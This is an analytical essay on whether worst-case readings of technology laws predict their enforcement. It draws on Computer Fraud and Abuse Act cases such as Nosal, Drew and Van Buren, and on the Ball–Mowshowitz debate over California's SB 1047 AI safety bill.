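# Do worst-case readings of technology laws predict how they are enforced?

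## How a prediction about a law can be tested

Arguments over a proposed technology law are mostly predictions about how it will be used. Critics warn of the most that the bill's wording would allow. Supporters point to its purpose and answer that no prosecutor or regulator will use it that way. Once the law has been in force for some years, both predictions can be compared with court cases, fines and changes in people's behavior.

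A dispute over the phrase "exceeds authorized access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against computer hacking, shows both kinds of reading. The act penalizes anyone who does this to a computer. David Nosal had left the executive search firm Korn/Ferry and wanted to start a competitor, so he persuaded former colleagues to download names and contact details from the firm's confidential database. The colleagues had valid logins, but company policy forbade them to disclose the data. Federal prosecutors charged Nosal with helping them exceed their authorized access.

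In *United States v. Nosal* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered the phrase "exceeds authorized access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The majority found that it could cover only people who open files that are off limits to them, or, as the government argued, also people who are allowed to open the files but use them for a forbidden purpose. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski described the extreme results of the government's reading. Many employers forbid personal use of office computers, so an employee who did a sudoku at work would be committing a federal crime. So would anyone who broke a dating site's terms of service by falsely claiming to be tall. The government promised not to prosecute minor violations, but Kozinski replied that "we shouldn't have to live at the mercy of our local prosecutor."

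Judge Barry Silverman, dissenting, called these examples "wacky hypotheticals". The case was about stealing an employer's data, and the subsection in the indictment required an intent to defraud, which people doing puzzles do not have. He and Kozinski disagreed because the same three words also appear in a neighbouring subsection that requires no fraud, and the act defines them once for both. Kozinski considered the definition's effect everywhere it applied, while Silverman would consider only the subsection before the court.

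Kozinski's account of the government's position is a worst-case reading, which assumes that enforcers and courts will apply a law as broadly as its words allow. Silverman's is a charitable reading, which assumes that they will apply it to the conduct lawmakers said they had in mind. These labels don't show who is right, and the majority conceded that the law's words could be read the government's way.

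### From the words to their effect

How a clause affects people depends on who may enforce it, what they choose to pursue, how courts interpret it, what the penalties are, and how people change their conduct before any enforcement. A prediction can be wrong about any of these.

A promise to enforce a law with restraint binds only the party that makes it, so it matters who else can sue. If only the government can bring cases, its enforcement discretion (its freedom not to pursue a violation) can meaningfully limit enforcement. A private right of action, which lets individuals or companies sue as well, removes much of that limit. Stephenson (2005) describes a strong form of it in the False Claims Act, which covers fraud by government contractors. A private person files the claim, and the Justice Department has sixty days to decide whether to join. If it declines, that person can continue alone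 and keep a substantial share of any money recovered. Stephenson writes that such suits add resources and put pressure on agencies that neglect their duties, but can also disrupt a regulator's plans and produce excessive enforcement.

Private lawsuits can cost a company far more than a regulator's fine. The Regulatory Review's *Private Actions Fill Public Gaps* (2025) describes how the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the sportswear company Under Armour $9 million for misleading investors. News of the investigation let shareholders revive a suit that a court had dismissed, and they settled for $434 million. Whether a law allows private suits is the easiest part of a prediction to check in advance, at least for federal law. Courts used to infer a private right to sue fairly freely, but since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling they have asked only whether Congress meant to create one.

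Enforcers also choose which cases to bring, and here good evidence supports the charitable reading. Stuntz (2001), in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law*, argued that anyone who reads criminal codes to learn who goes to prison "will be seriously misled", because broad definitions of crime mainly give power to prosecutors. O'Sullivan (2014) reports a related argument that federal prosecutors ignore many of the crimes on the books because their time is limited. But prosecutors can also use their discretion to charge someone unpopular. Kozinski's example was a mother who posed as a teenage boy on the social network MySpace and bullied her daughter's classmate. The Justice Department had no obvious computer crime to charge, so it charged her with breaking MySpace's rules against lying about oneself.

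Courts can also test a prediction by deciding what the law means. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, searched a police database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000, in an FBI sting. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that a person "exceeds authorized access" only by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. Van Buren had been entitled to use the database, so the Court overturned his conviction. Lawyers call this a narrowing construction, meaning that the court chooses a narrower meaning than the words would allow. The majority treated the worst case as evidence of the law's meaning, because it found it implausible that Congress had made criminals of millions of people who read the news at work. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, saw no reason to give a hypothetical that much weight, noting that federal law already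 makes it a crime to remove a grain of sand from the National Mall.

Courts often narrow statutes in this way. Sidhu (2025), in *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context*, collects recent examples and quotes a federal judge who called them "nearly an annual event". In one, prosecutors charged a woman named Bond under a chemical weapons statute for putting caustic substances on things her husband's lover was likely to touch. The Supreme Court refused to read the statute, which was about warfare and terrorism, as a general ban on poisoning.

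Under American vagueness doctrine, a court may strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it gives police and prosecutors no real standard to follow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025), this test is hard to meet, courts must try a narrower meaning first, and they tolerate more imprecision in civil laws. Johnson (2023) argues that the official test hardly explains the Supreme Court's decisions, which makes it a poor basis for forecasts. Hessick (2017) points out that a law can be clear and still so broad that it gives people little notice and leaves everything to the prosecutor, a problem the test misses. Many worst-case readings are complaints about this kind of breadth.

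Under the rule of lenity, a judge who still doubts what a criminal law covers after using the usual tools of interpretation decides for the defendant. In 1820 Chief Justice John Marshall relied on the rule when he refused to read "high seas" as including a river in China where a killing took place. Courts have not settled how much doubt the rule requires. Harawa explains in *Reviving lenity* that some rulings ask for a reasonable doubt and others for a "grievous ambiguity", and that every federal appeals court has used both tests. Johnson (2025) argues in *Major-Questions Lenity* that the Supreme Court left the strict tradition nearly a century ago. The Ninth Circuit relied on lenity in Nosal's case, but the Supreme Court said in Van Buren's that the rule did not apply. Lenity is therefore a rather unreliable answer for a law's supporters to give its critics.

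How much any of this matters depends on the penalties. A basic violation of the computer fraud clause is a misdemeanour, but aggravating factors can raise the maximum sentence to ten years in prison. Victims who suffer damage or loss can also sue. Some laws set statutory damages, a sum the defendant owes for each violation without any proof of loss. Under these laws, a company that repeats a small mistake with every customer can owe a very large amount.

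The last link is what lawyers call a chilling effect, in which people who fear liability give up lawful conduct. This can happen even if no one brings a case. The First Amendment Encyclopedia quotes the Supreme Court as saying that vague laws lead speakers to "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they would if its boundaries were clear.

### Scoring a prediction

Legal predictions are rarely checked. One exception involves law professors at elite schools who confidently forecast that federal courts would reject every challenge to the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010. In *Constitutional Prognostication*, Hyman compared their forecasts with the rulings and found that the forecasts did badly.

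The same comparison works for warnings about a law's effects if the scorer records the date of the prediction and the reading behind it, meaning which words the critic stretched and how far, before looking at the outcome. The date matters because the text of a law can change. The computer fraud clause at first protected only certain financial information, and Congress later extended it to practically any information on any computer connected to the internet, so a warning from the 1980s and one from 2012 concern different versions of the law. The scorer then compares the prediction with the enforcement record (the cases, rulings, penalties and settlements under the law once it is in force) and with what people did, and assigns the result to one of five classes.

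| Result | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Came true | Enforcers or private plaintiffs pursued the conduct that critics had named, and courts let them |
| Came true and was then cut back | The same, until a court, legislature or regulator narrowed the law |
| Did not happen | No such cases, or only failed ones, over a period long enough to expect some |
| Happened without enforcement | People gave up lawful conduct although few or no cases followed |
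| Foreseen by nobody | A use or a harm that neither critics nor supporters had described |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gave a useful example in its brief in the Nosal case. It argued that the government's reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could make criminals of millions of workers who sent a personal email or checked sports scores, and leave them open to prosecution at the government's whim. This argument contains two predictions, one about what the law's words would cover and one about prosecution. The first came true for a time. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* reports that many courts had found people liable for using permitted access for a prohibited purpose, until the Supreme Court stopped them.

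The other prediction is about who would suffer, and these rulings offer little evidence for it. The Ninth Circuit found one employer that had invoked the act against a worker for checking Facebook and sending personal email, but this was a civil counterclaim and the judge dismissed it. The people convicted under the broad reading had generally done something worse, such as the Social Security employee who looked up the personal details of former girlfriends. Supporters' assurances can be tested the same way. "We won't prosecute minor violations" is also a prediction made on a known date, and the MySpace prosecution is evidence against it.

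Bond's case probably belongs in the last row of the table. A warning that prosecutors would use a chemical weapons law against a betrayed wife would have sounded a lot like one of Silverman's hypotheticals.

### Where the test can mislead

Famous controversies are over-represented because people write briefs against laws that worry them, and the Supreme Court mostly hears cases where lower courts disagree. A count of warnings that came true among well-known laws is therefore weak evidence of how likely a warning about an ordinary bill is to come true.

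Court records omit violations that nobody pursues. They would not show whether millions of workers broke the computer fraud law, as the government interpreted it, by reading the news. They also omit some of the possible harm. Kozinski worried that an employer might get rid of a troublesome worker by threatening to call the FBI, and if the worker resigned in response, there would be no lawsuit. An absence of cases may therefore mean either that the law was harmless or that its effects never reached court.

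A prediction about a law can also fail because lawmakers or courts acted on the warning, which makes a persuasive critic look wrong. An early version of the computer fraud law expressly covered people who used their access for unauthorized "purposes". Congress removed the word in 1986, and two senators explained that the change eliminated one of the "murkier grounds of liability". The Ninth Circuit's majority adopted much the same concern that EFF had raised with it. The score should reflect a warning's effect where drafts, memos or rulings show it, but often no such documents will exist.

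Finally, the result depends on when the prediction is checked. The current definition of "exceeds authorized access" dates from 1986, but the earliest appeals court ruling in the Supreme Court's list of decisions on both sides of the dispute came in 2001. All four listed rulings through 2010 took the broad view, and all four later ones took the narrow view. Someone who checked the prediction after one year, or even ten, might well have concluded that it had not come true. In 2010 they would have concluded that it had, and since 2021 that it had come true but the broad view was later cut back.

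Six laws have had time to build up a record, and each bears on a different link in the chain:

- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the best case for studying how far prosecutors restrain themselves.
- The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, or DMCA, bans people from breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, and courts have had to decide whether that includes locks on things like printers and garage doors.
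- Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans, and lets individuals sue for fixed sums.
- The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, has since 2018 allowed fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.
- FOSTA, an American law of 2018 against online sex trafficking, made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution, and many sites reacted before any prosecutor did.
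- Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post, and its reach owes a great deal to one early ruling.

The AI laws are much younger. California's governor vetoed one prominent bill, SB 1047, in 2024. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models), and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 are in force. As of December 2026, both are still as new as the computer fraud clause was before any appeals court had ruled on it.

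## Two views on how to read a bill

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to put safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Long before the veto, two newsletter writers disagreed about how to read the bill. One warned about what its wording would permit, and the other replied that nobody would ever apply it that way. They answered each other clause by clause, so their exchange shows the reasoning behind each view fairly clearly.

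Dean Ball, then at Stanford's Hoover Institution, began the debate with *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (2024) in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He predicted that SB 1047 would in effect outlaw new open-source AI models, which anyone may download and modify. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, replied in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024) that this was a "maximalist anti-realist reading". Ball published a rebuttal a week after his first post.

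The two also disagree about whether advanced AI could destroy humanity, and Ball thought this was behind their dispute over the bill. He may have been right, since what people think of a bill's purpose probably affects how they read it. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, said on the Lawfare podcast after the veto that SB 1047 had become a litmus test for membership in the AI safety community.

Since writing the 2024 posts, Ball has been a senior AI adviser in the White House and a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In June 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reported that he would join OpenAI on 6 July to lead a new policy team. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Ball helped advise, lists him as working there. OpenAI trains the kind of model that SB 1047 was about, which is a reason for caution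 with anything he writes about such laws now, but he wrote the 2024 posts more than two years before he took the job.

### Disputes that reading could settle

Part of the disagreement was about the bill's text rather than its enforcement. Ball correctly wrote that developers would have duties before they trained a model, but Mowshowitz saw no such rule. Ball then quoted the clause, which begins "Before initiating training" and lists nine duties for a developer who cannot first determine that the model is safe, including refraining from training if an unreasonable risk remains.

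Ball's warning about prison was weaker. Developers could certify under penalty of perjury that a model was safe, and Ball wrote that a developer who was wrong would be guilty of a felony. In his rebuttal he conceded that perjury usually requires knowingly making a false statement, but said that he chose to read the bill as written. However, Wiener had written "perjury" into the bill, and the word's ordinary legal meaning excludes honest mistakes. Ball misread this clause, so his warning should not count for or against worst-case readings in general.

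They were also talking about different periods. Mowshowitz said that the bill would cover no open model that existed then. Ball said that he was worried about the years ahead, because he expected open models to soon match GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Both were right about the periods they had in mind. In July 2024 Meta released an open model, the largest version of Llama 3.1, that scored close to GPT-4 in Meta's own tests. As technology advances, a clause can come to cover more people even if its wording stays the same.

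### Ball's case for the text

When Mowshowitz called Ball's reading maximalist, Ball answered that he knew of no other practical way to analyse legislation. Courts had decided few cases on the subject, so an analyst could not predict rulings from earlier ones. An analyst who did not rely on the wording would have to guess at the temperament of officials not yet appointed. Ball did make an exception for the bill's definition of artificial intelligence. He thought it was too broad, but left it out of his criticism because he suspected that a court would narrow it.

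He also denied that officials always go easy on people. His example of law enforced as written was nuclear power, and he told doubters to ask anyone who had tried to build a plant in the past half century. The example fits laws that require approval in advance much better than laws that punish violations afterwards. Nobody may build a reactor in the United States until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses it, so the commission can stop a project by withholding its approval. Under a law that punishes violations afterwards, the conduct goes ahead if officials do nothing. SB 1047 was mostly of the second type. In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024), a long defence of the bill from that May, Mowshowitz pointed out that developers would never have needed the government's approval in advance.

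Ball next claimed that for two decades federal agencies had stretched old laws to their breaking point to gain as much power as they could. He gave no examples, but they are easy to find. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, barred landlords across the country from evicting many tenants who could not pay rent. It relied on a 1944 law that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. The Trump administration issued the order and the Biden administration extended it, which fits Ball's view that both parties do this. The worst-case reading of the 1944 law was therefore in force for nearly a year, until the Supreme Court ended the ban in August 2021.

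Mowshowitz argued that officials have discretion in enforcing laws, and that if they enforced all of them strictly, everyone would be in jail within a week. Ball agreed that enforcement is uneven and said that this was what worried him. Once officials choose which violations to pursue, he said, the question becomes "whose discretion is decisive". He expected AI to become more political and enforcers to follow the politics. He also warned against excusing a poorly written bill because the officials in charge would probably share one's own priorities.

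Mowshowitz took this concern seriously when he read a different proposal. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill that would require companies to get permits to train and release the most advanced AI systems. Officials would score each application, partly on the applicant's reputation. In *RTFB: On the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill* (2024), Mowshowitz wrote that this could lead to denying Elon Musk a permit or shutting out newcomers, and that he did not trust the process. He still supported most of the bill's core ideas. His trust in officials' discretion evidently depended on what powers they would have.

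Ball's remaining point was that courts do narrow laws, but only through litigation, which takes time and can bankrupt a young company before it has tried its idea. A large firm can treat a lawsuit as an expense and wait for a favourable ruling, but a startup with eighteen months of cash cannot, and may settle or drop the product even if its lawyers think it would win. Under the scoring used here, such a law would count as "came true and was then cut back", which understates the harm to companies that closed before courts narrowed it.

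### Courts that refuse to rely on restraint

American judges often share Ball's unwillingness to count on good behaviour. The leading modern example is *McDonnell v. United States* (2016). Bob McDonnell, a former governor of Virginia, and his wife had accepted $175,000 in loans, gifts and other benefits from Jonnie Williams, whose company made a nutritional supplement from a compound found in tobacco. Williams wanted the state's public universities to study it. Prosecutors had to show that McDonnell had committed, or agreed to commit, an "official act" in return. They argued that arranging meetings for Williams, hosting events and contacting other officials were enough.

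The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that an official act is a decision or action on a specific matter that involves a formal exercise of government power, and that setting up a meeting does not qualify on its own. Chief Justice John Roberts gave an example of what could happen under the government's view. Homeowners might take an official along on their annual trip to a ball game and later ask why it took five days to restore their electricity after a storm. If the official then made a call for them, both sides would have to worry about a bribery charge. The government answered, in effect, that it would not bring such cases. Roberts replied that the Court could not interpret a criminal statute on the assumption that the government would use it responsibly.

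The Court said the same in 2024, in a case about James Snyder, a former Indiana mayor who took $13,000 from a truck company after his city had bought its trucks. The question was whether a federal bribery law also covered gifts given after an official has acted. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wondered whether students who bought their professor a meal at Chipotle would be committing a crime. The government promised to leave small cases alone. The columnist Stephen Carter quotes the majority's reply that the Court had rejected such promises "time and again". One of the Court's other reasons was that, on the government's reading, a gift to a local official could bring ten years in prison, but the same gift to a federal official only two.

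These rulings support Ball's way of reading a bill but weaken his predictions. Judges do not accept promises of restraint as an answer. But as in Van Buren's case, they respond to the extreme example by choosing a narrower meaning, so the result that Ball fears is also an argument for the defence. However, the rule concerns criminal statutes, whereas SB 1047 relied mainly on civil suits by the state's attorney general. It also came late for McDonnell. Prosecutors charged him in January 2014, a jury convicted him that September, and the Supreme Court did not rule for him until June 2016. Prosecutors dropped the case a few months later.

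### Mowshowitz's case for expecting restraint

Mowshowitz's basic claim is that officials do not enforce laws "as written, reliably and without discretion", and that courts could not handle the cases if they did. An analysis that assumes full enforcement therefore misdescribes how a law would work in practice. He added that such analyses tend to assume maximum enforcement wherever it would do harm and none wherever it would help.

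He noted that federal prosecutors bring about 300 to 400 perjury cases a year, out of more than 80,000 criminal cases. He also counted nine convictions in California in 2022 for perjury, contempt and intimidation together, none in the district that includes San Francisco. He added that lying on a tax return or a loan application can also be perjury, and that hardly anyone goes to prison for it.

The numbers support Mowshowitz, though less than they seem to. Perjury is a small part of prosecutors' work, but the numbers don't measure what share of false statements goes unpunished. They also appear to come from the federal courts, while state prosecutors would have handled a false certificate under SB 1047. Most false forms attract no attention, but a false safety certificate from a famous AI company would attract a lot if it were discovered after a disaster. For a developer who made an honest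 mistake, his legal argument that a mistake is not perjury was stronger.

He also gave a reason why lawmakers might want broad wording. If officials could enforce only the letter of a safety rule, companies would hire people to find gaps in it, and the legislature would have to write a much stricter rule to get the same safety. A broadly worded rule enforced with some judgment can therefore burden companies less than a narrowly worded rule enforced to the letter. On this view, broad wording is poor evidence of broad intentions, and a reader who treats it as a threat has misunderstood its purpose. The weakness, which Ball had identified, is that the arrangement works only as well as the people exercising that judgment.

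Mowshowitz was harshest about critics who say the same thing about every proposal. He argued that if someone predicts the ruin of an industry whenever a legislator suggests a rule, nobody learns anything about the rule from the prediction. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 10 out of every 100 technology bills would do serious harm. A critic who warns about all 100 is right 10 percent of the time, which is the probability of harm a listener would have assumed without the warning. A critic who warns about 8 of the 10 harmful bills and 18 of the 90 harmless ones is right 8 times out of 26, or about 31 percent of the time, so this critic's warning should slightly more than triple the listener's estimate.

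In his April post, Mowshowitz described the kind of critic he wanted, one who would say that courts would readily reject one bill, that another was constitutional but unworkable, and that a third would survive because of how the Supreme Court reads the Constitution today. Ideally the critic would add probabilities, including the chance that each bill would pass. Mowshowitz did some of this himself by opening a prediction market on whether SB 1047 would become law. But neither he nor Ball put a number on their main disagreement, which was how officials would use the bill if it passed.

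The complaint about crying wolf does not fit Ball very well. He had recently called for mandatory safety and reliability standards for AI in particular industries, and had written an article supporting reporting requirements for the most advanced models. As Mowshowitz admitted, even a critic who always warns can be useful, because the reasons can be good even when the alarm is unwarranted. If a critic quotes a clause and describes a bad result, anyone can check whether the clause allows that result.

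Mowshowitz did this kind of checking in May, when he gathered every objection to SB 1047 that he could find. He called it an "excellent exercise" to imagine a law in the hands of a government that meant harm, as long as nobody mistook the exercise for a forecast. One objection was that someone could take an open model, spend far more on further training than the original developer had, and leave that developer responsible for the result. Mowshowitz did not expect regulators or courts to allow this, but he saw no reason to take the chance. He proposed moving the responsibility once the new training used a quarter of the original computing power or passed the bill's size threshold, whichever was lower.

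### Law as a forecast

The idea that law should be judged by what happens in practice is older than either writer. In "The Path of the Law" (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., a Massachusetts judge who later joined the U.S. Supreme Court, told law students that the law consists of "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He suggested that they think like a bad man, who has no interest in ethics and wants to know only what a court will do to him. In his view, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make people suffer if they act in a certain way.

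Mowshowitz's position is much like Holmes's. If no court would punish a developer for an honest mistake, then on Holmes's account the law does not forbid honest mistakes, however alarming the clause looks. Holmes also said that the future of legal study belonged to people who had mastered statistics and economics, which is close to asking for probabilities.

But Holmes's lawyers made their predictions from statutes, treatises and centuries of reported cases. A new bill has no cases, as Ball pointed out, so the text is most of the evidence for a prediction. Holmes was writing about courts, while a company also wants to know whether anyone will investigate, what a defence will cost and whether customers will leave in the meantime. The bad man might be a poor model for a large company, where the person who signs the form may prefer giving up a lawful product to explaining a lawsuit to the board.

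Nobody seems to have measured how often worst-case readings of technology laws come true. The nearest systematic evidence is about the cost of regulations. "On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates" (2000), by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, compared cost forecasts for 28 regulations with later studies of their actual costs. Many of the rules came from the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulate pollution and workplace safety. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

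These overestimates support the charitable reading less than they first appear to. For the two agencies' rules, forecasts of cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were often accurate, and when they missed they were too low about as often as too high. The forecast totals were too high largely because the rules changed less than expected. Forecasters had misjudged what would have happened without the rules, and some firms did not comply. Noncompliance is a version of Mowshowitz's point, because a rule that people partly ignore costs less than the same rule on paper. Such a rule also does less good, and the three economists warned that forecasters may have overestimated the benefits too. Rules that relied on economic incentives, such as tradable permits, had consistently lower unit costs than forecast, apparently in large part because companies found cheaper methods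 that nobody had foreseen.

The study is only an analogy here. It measured dollars, while Ball and Mowshowitz argued about which conduct officials would punish. The forecasts mostly came from the regulators' side, so they are weak evidence of how accurate opponents are. An emissions limit also leaves less room for interpretation than a phrase like "exceeds authorized access". And the economists could include only rules that someone had later studied. The study still gives a law's critics and supporters some reason to expect that the law will do somewhat less than its text suggests.

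### The argument from biased enforcement

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that enforcement is lenient towards some people and harsh towards others. If so, Mowshowitz's account is less reassuring than it would be if enforcement were simply lenient. Dickinson defends legal restraint, by which he means leaving most new technologies to general law such as fraud, contract and negligence. One of his reasons is that supporters of a new statute compare today's flawed law with an ideal version of the new one, when they should compare it with the new one as real officials would run it. The economist Harold Demsetz called the mistake of comparing with an ideal the nirvana approach.

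Dickinson argues that no agency can pursue every violation, so it must choose, and that politics, ideology and personal ambition affect the choice. Agencies often follow unpublished guidelines, so outsiders can't easily check whether they treat similar cases alike. Officials also have careers to protect. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, has reason to be too strict, because regulators who approve a harmful drug make headlines, while patients who die waiting for a good one go mostly unnoticed. Dickinson thinks AI would make these problems worse, because the facts about it are uncertain, which gives officials more discretion.

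He cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a technology law gone wrong. His examples of political bias are critics' accusations that the Internal Revenue Service singled out conservative groups under President Obama and that the Department of Education investigated elite universities for political reasons under President Trump.

The evidence is weaker than the theory. Dickinson gives examples and describes incentives, but he does not count how often enforcers single out disfavoured targets. His footnote on the tax case cites a 2017 news report that the agency had scrutinised groups across party lines, and a law review article that found it had followed appropriate procedures. The incentives also conflict, since officials who fear bad publicity may enforce too much and officials who hope for a job in the industry may enforce too little. Dickinson accepts this and says only that officials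 will not be neutral. That is a sensible reason to distrust promises, but a legislator cannot use it to predict whether a particular clause will be overused or ignored.

The argument also applies to old laws, which are often broad. Prosecutors can use an old fraud statute against someone they dislike. Dickinson's preference for general law makes more sense where private parties bring the cases and judges develop the rules slowly, as with negligence. Even there, the power to choose targets passes from officials to anybody with a grievance.

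### Where the two views part

The exchange and the evidence around it reduce to five disagreements about what happens before or after a bill passes. Each can be tested against at least one law.

| Point in dispute | Worst-case reading | Charitable reading | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do enforcers use a law's full reach? | Yes, at least against people they dislike or when a case brings publicity | Rarely, because they have limited time and more serious cases | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, GDPR |
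| Do courts narrow it? | Late and at the defendant's expense, if at all | Usually, when the result would be absurd | DMCA, Section 230 |
| Who may sue? | Private plaintiffs will bring any case that pays | Lawmakers can leave enforcement to officials, who show restraint | Illinois's biometric privacy law |
| Does it bite unenforced? | Yes, because careful people stay well away from the line | Little, because people learn what officials actually pursue | FOSTA |
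| Does criticism change the text? | Yes, because extreme examples show drafters what to fix | Only if critics name a clause and a remedy, instead of predicting ruin every time | SB 1047 and other AI bills |

A court can narrow a law only if someone contests a case, so a law that everyone obeys out of fear may keep its widest meaning for years. An early ruling, whether broad or narrow, can settle how all later enforcers read the law.

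## The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and prosecutors' restraint

Congress passed the first version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1984 and the modern version in 1986. Four decades of cases show how far federal prosecutors go when a law's wording would let them charge almost anyone who uses a computer.

The Act's broadest offence covers anyone who deliberately accesses a computer "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access" to it, and thereby gets information from a "protected computer". Orin Kerr (2013), in *Written Statement of Orin S. Kerr*, told a House subcommittee that the information and "protected computer" requirements exclude very little. Reading a web page is enough to obtain information, and since 2008 a "protected" computer has meant practically any device with a data processor, which Kerr thought might include some toasters. Liability therefore depends almost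 entirely on whether the person had authorization.

The act does not define "access" or "without authorization". It defines "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to get or change information that one is "not entitled so to obtain or alter", but it does not say what makes a person entitled. If entitlement depends on the owner's written rules, then violating a website's terms of service can be a crime. Kerr noted that companies draft these terms very broadly, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and never meant them to define crimes. He imagined a political blog open only to people who plan to vote Republican. Under this reading, a Democrat who knew the rule and read the blog anyway would have committed a federal crime, because deliberately breaking a known rule would satisfy the act's intent requirement.

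### Kerr's warning

Kerr, a law professor, has taken a side in this debate. He worked on computer crime at the Justice Department from 1998 to 2001 and later defended people pro bono against broad readings of the act. But his warning is easy to test because he published it early and identified the specific words that worried him.

Congress began allowing victims to bring civil suits under the Act in 1994, and in *Cybercrime's Scope* (2003), Kerr objected to several recent rulings in such suits. In one 2001 case, a travel company had used a program to collect prices from a rival's public website. A former employee of the rival had helped design the program, in breach of a confidentiality agreement, and a federal appeals court found that the company had probably exceeded its authorized access.

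No court had yet applied this reasoning in a criminal case. But courts normally give a statute's words the same meaning in civil and criminal cases, so Kerr thought the rulings could make "millions of Americans criminally liable" for the way they sent email and used the web. He proposed limiting the act to people who get past a technical barrier, such as a password. The magazine Reason (2012) reported that by 2010 he was calling the law "breathtakingly broad".

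### Drew, Swartz and Auernheimer

The MySpace prosecution that Kozinski cited in Nosal's case was the clearest criminal use of the theory. According to the indictment, Lori Drew of O'Fallon, Missouri, and others used a fake profile of a sixteen-year-old boy to flirt with Megan Meier, a thirteen-year-old former classmate of Drew's daughter. The supposed boy then told Megan that the world would be better without her, and she killed herself the same day. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles could bring the case because MySpace kept its servers in Los Angeles County. They charged Drew in 2008 with unauthorized access because the fake profile broke MySpace's terms.

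The jury acquitted Drew of the felony counts, which required a purpose of causing emotional distress, and could not agree on a conspiracy count. It convicted her of the misdemeanour version, which required only unauthorized access. In *United States v. Drew*, Judge George Wu described how little MySpace's terms of service meant to users, who could join by ticking a box without opening them. The terms banned posting someone's photograph without consent and knowingly giving false information. MySpace had more than 400 million profiles and no way to tell how many broke the rules.

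In August 2009 Wu overturned the convictions. *Lori Drew Opinion Handed Down*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, summarises his reasoning that the act would be unconstitutional if breaking terms of service were enough by itself to violate it. But the Digital Media Law Project's *Judge Issues Opinion Overturning Lori Drew's Conviction* notes that Wu apparently still thought the felony charge was constitutional, because it also required a harmful purpose. Drew received no sentence, but she spent more than a year under indictment.

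The case against Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist, never reached a ruling. In 2010 and 2011 he used the guest network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to download millions of academic articles from the digital library JSTOR. Guests could read the articles, but the rules forbade copying them in bulk. This was a closer case than Drew's because he also connected a laptop in a wiring closet and changed its network address when the university and JSTOR blocked it. Prosecutors first brought charges with a maximum of 35 years in prison, and later charges raised the maximum to about 50. They also offered a plea deal of around six months. Swartz killed himself in January 2013, three months before the trial.

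Supporters of a broad law can fairly say that nobody expected Swartz to serve 50 years. But such a law gives prosecutors bargaining power even if they never ask a judge for the maximum sentence, because defendants have to consider that maximum when deciding whether to plead guilty.

Andrew Auernheimer did go to prison. In 2010 he and a partner, Daniel Spitler, noticed that AT&T's website would reveal an iPad owner's email address, without asking for a password, to anyone who sent it the right device number. Spitler wrote a program that guessed the numbers and collected about 114,000 addresses, which Auernheimer passed to the news site Gawker. A New Jersey jury convicted Auernheimer of conspiring to access AT&T's computers without authorization and of identity fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months.

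In April 2014 a federal appeals court threw out the convictions because neither the two men nor the servers had been in New Jersey. The court did not decide whether the access was a crime, although it noted in a footnote that prosecutors had shown no breach of a password gate or similar barrier. Auernheimer was freed after serving about thirteen months, so under the scoring used here the broad reading came true for him.

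### Nosal, Sandvig and Van Buren

Prosecutors charged David Nosal on the theory that his colleagues had violated the Act by breaking company policy. The Ninth Circuit rejected that theory in 2012. Besides the sudoku player and the exaggerated dating profile, Kozinski mentioned selling a prohibited item on Craigslist, which he joked would earn the seller a "handsome orange jumpsuit". None of these people had faced prosecution. The ruling ended the charges that depended on company policy, but Nosal's case continued because his colleagues, after leaving Korn/Ferry and losing their logins, had borrowed the password of his former assistant, who still worked there.

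A jury convicted Nosal in 2013 of access "without authorization" and of stealing trade secrets. The judge sentenced him to a year and a day. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit upheld the hacking convictions by two votes to one. Judge Stephen Reinhardt, dissenting, feared that the ruling would make it a crime to share passwords with family. Earlier warnings had concerned the act's other phrase, "exceeds authorized access".

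Christian Sandvig and his fellow researchers wanted to learn whether hiring websites discriminate by race or sex. Some of them planned to do it with profiles of invented job seekers, which the websites' terms forbade. In 2016, with the American Civil Liberties Union, they sued the government to establish that this was legal, though no prosecutor had charged them. The Justice Department argued that they faced no real threat, citing its guidelines on when to bring charges. In 2018 Judge John Bates let part of the case go ahead anyway. In March 2020 he ruled that breaking a website's terms is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and dismissed the suit because the researchers no longer needed protection.

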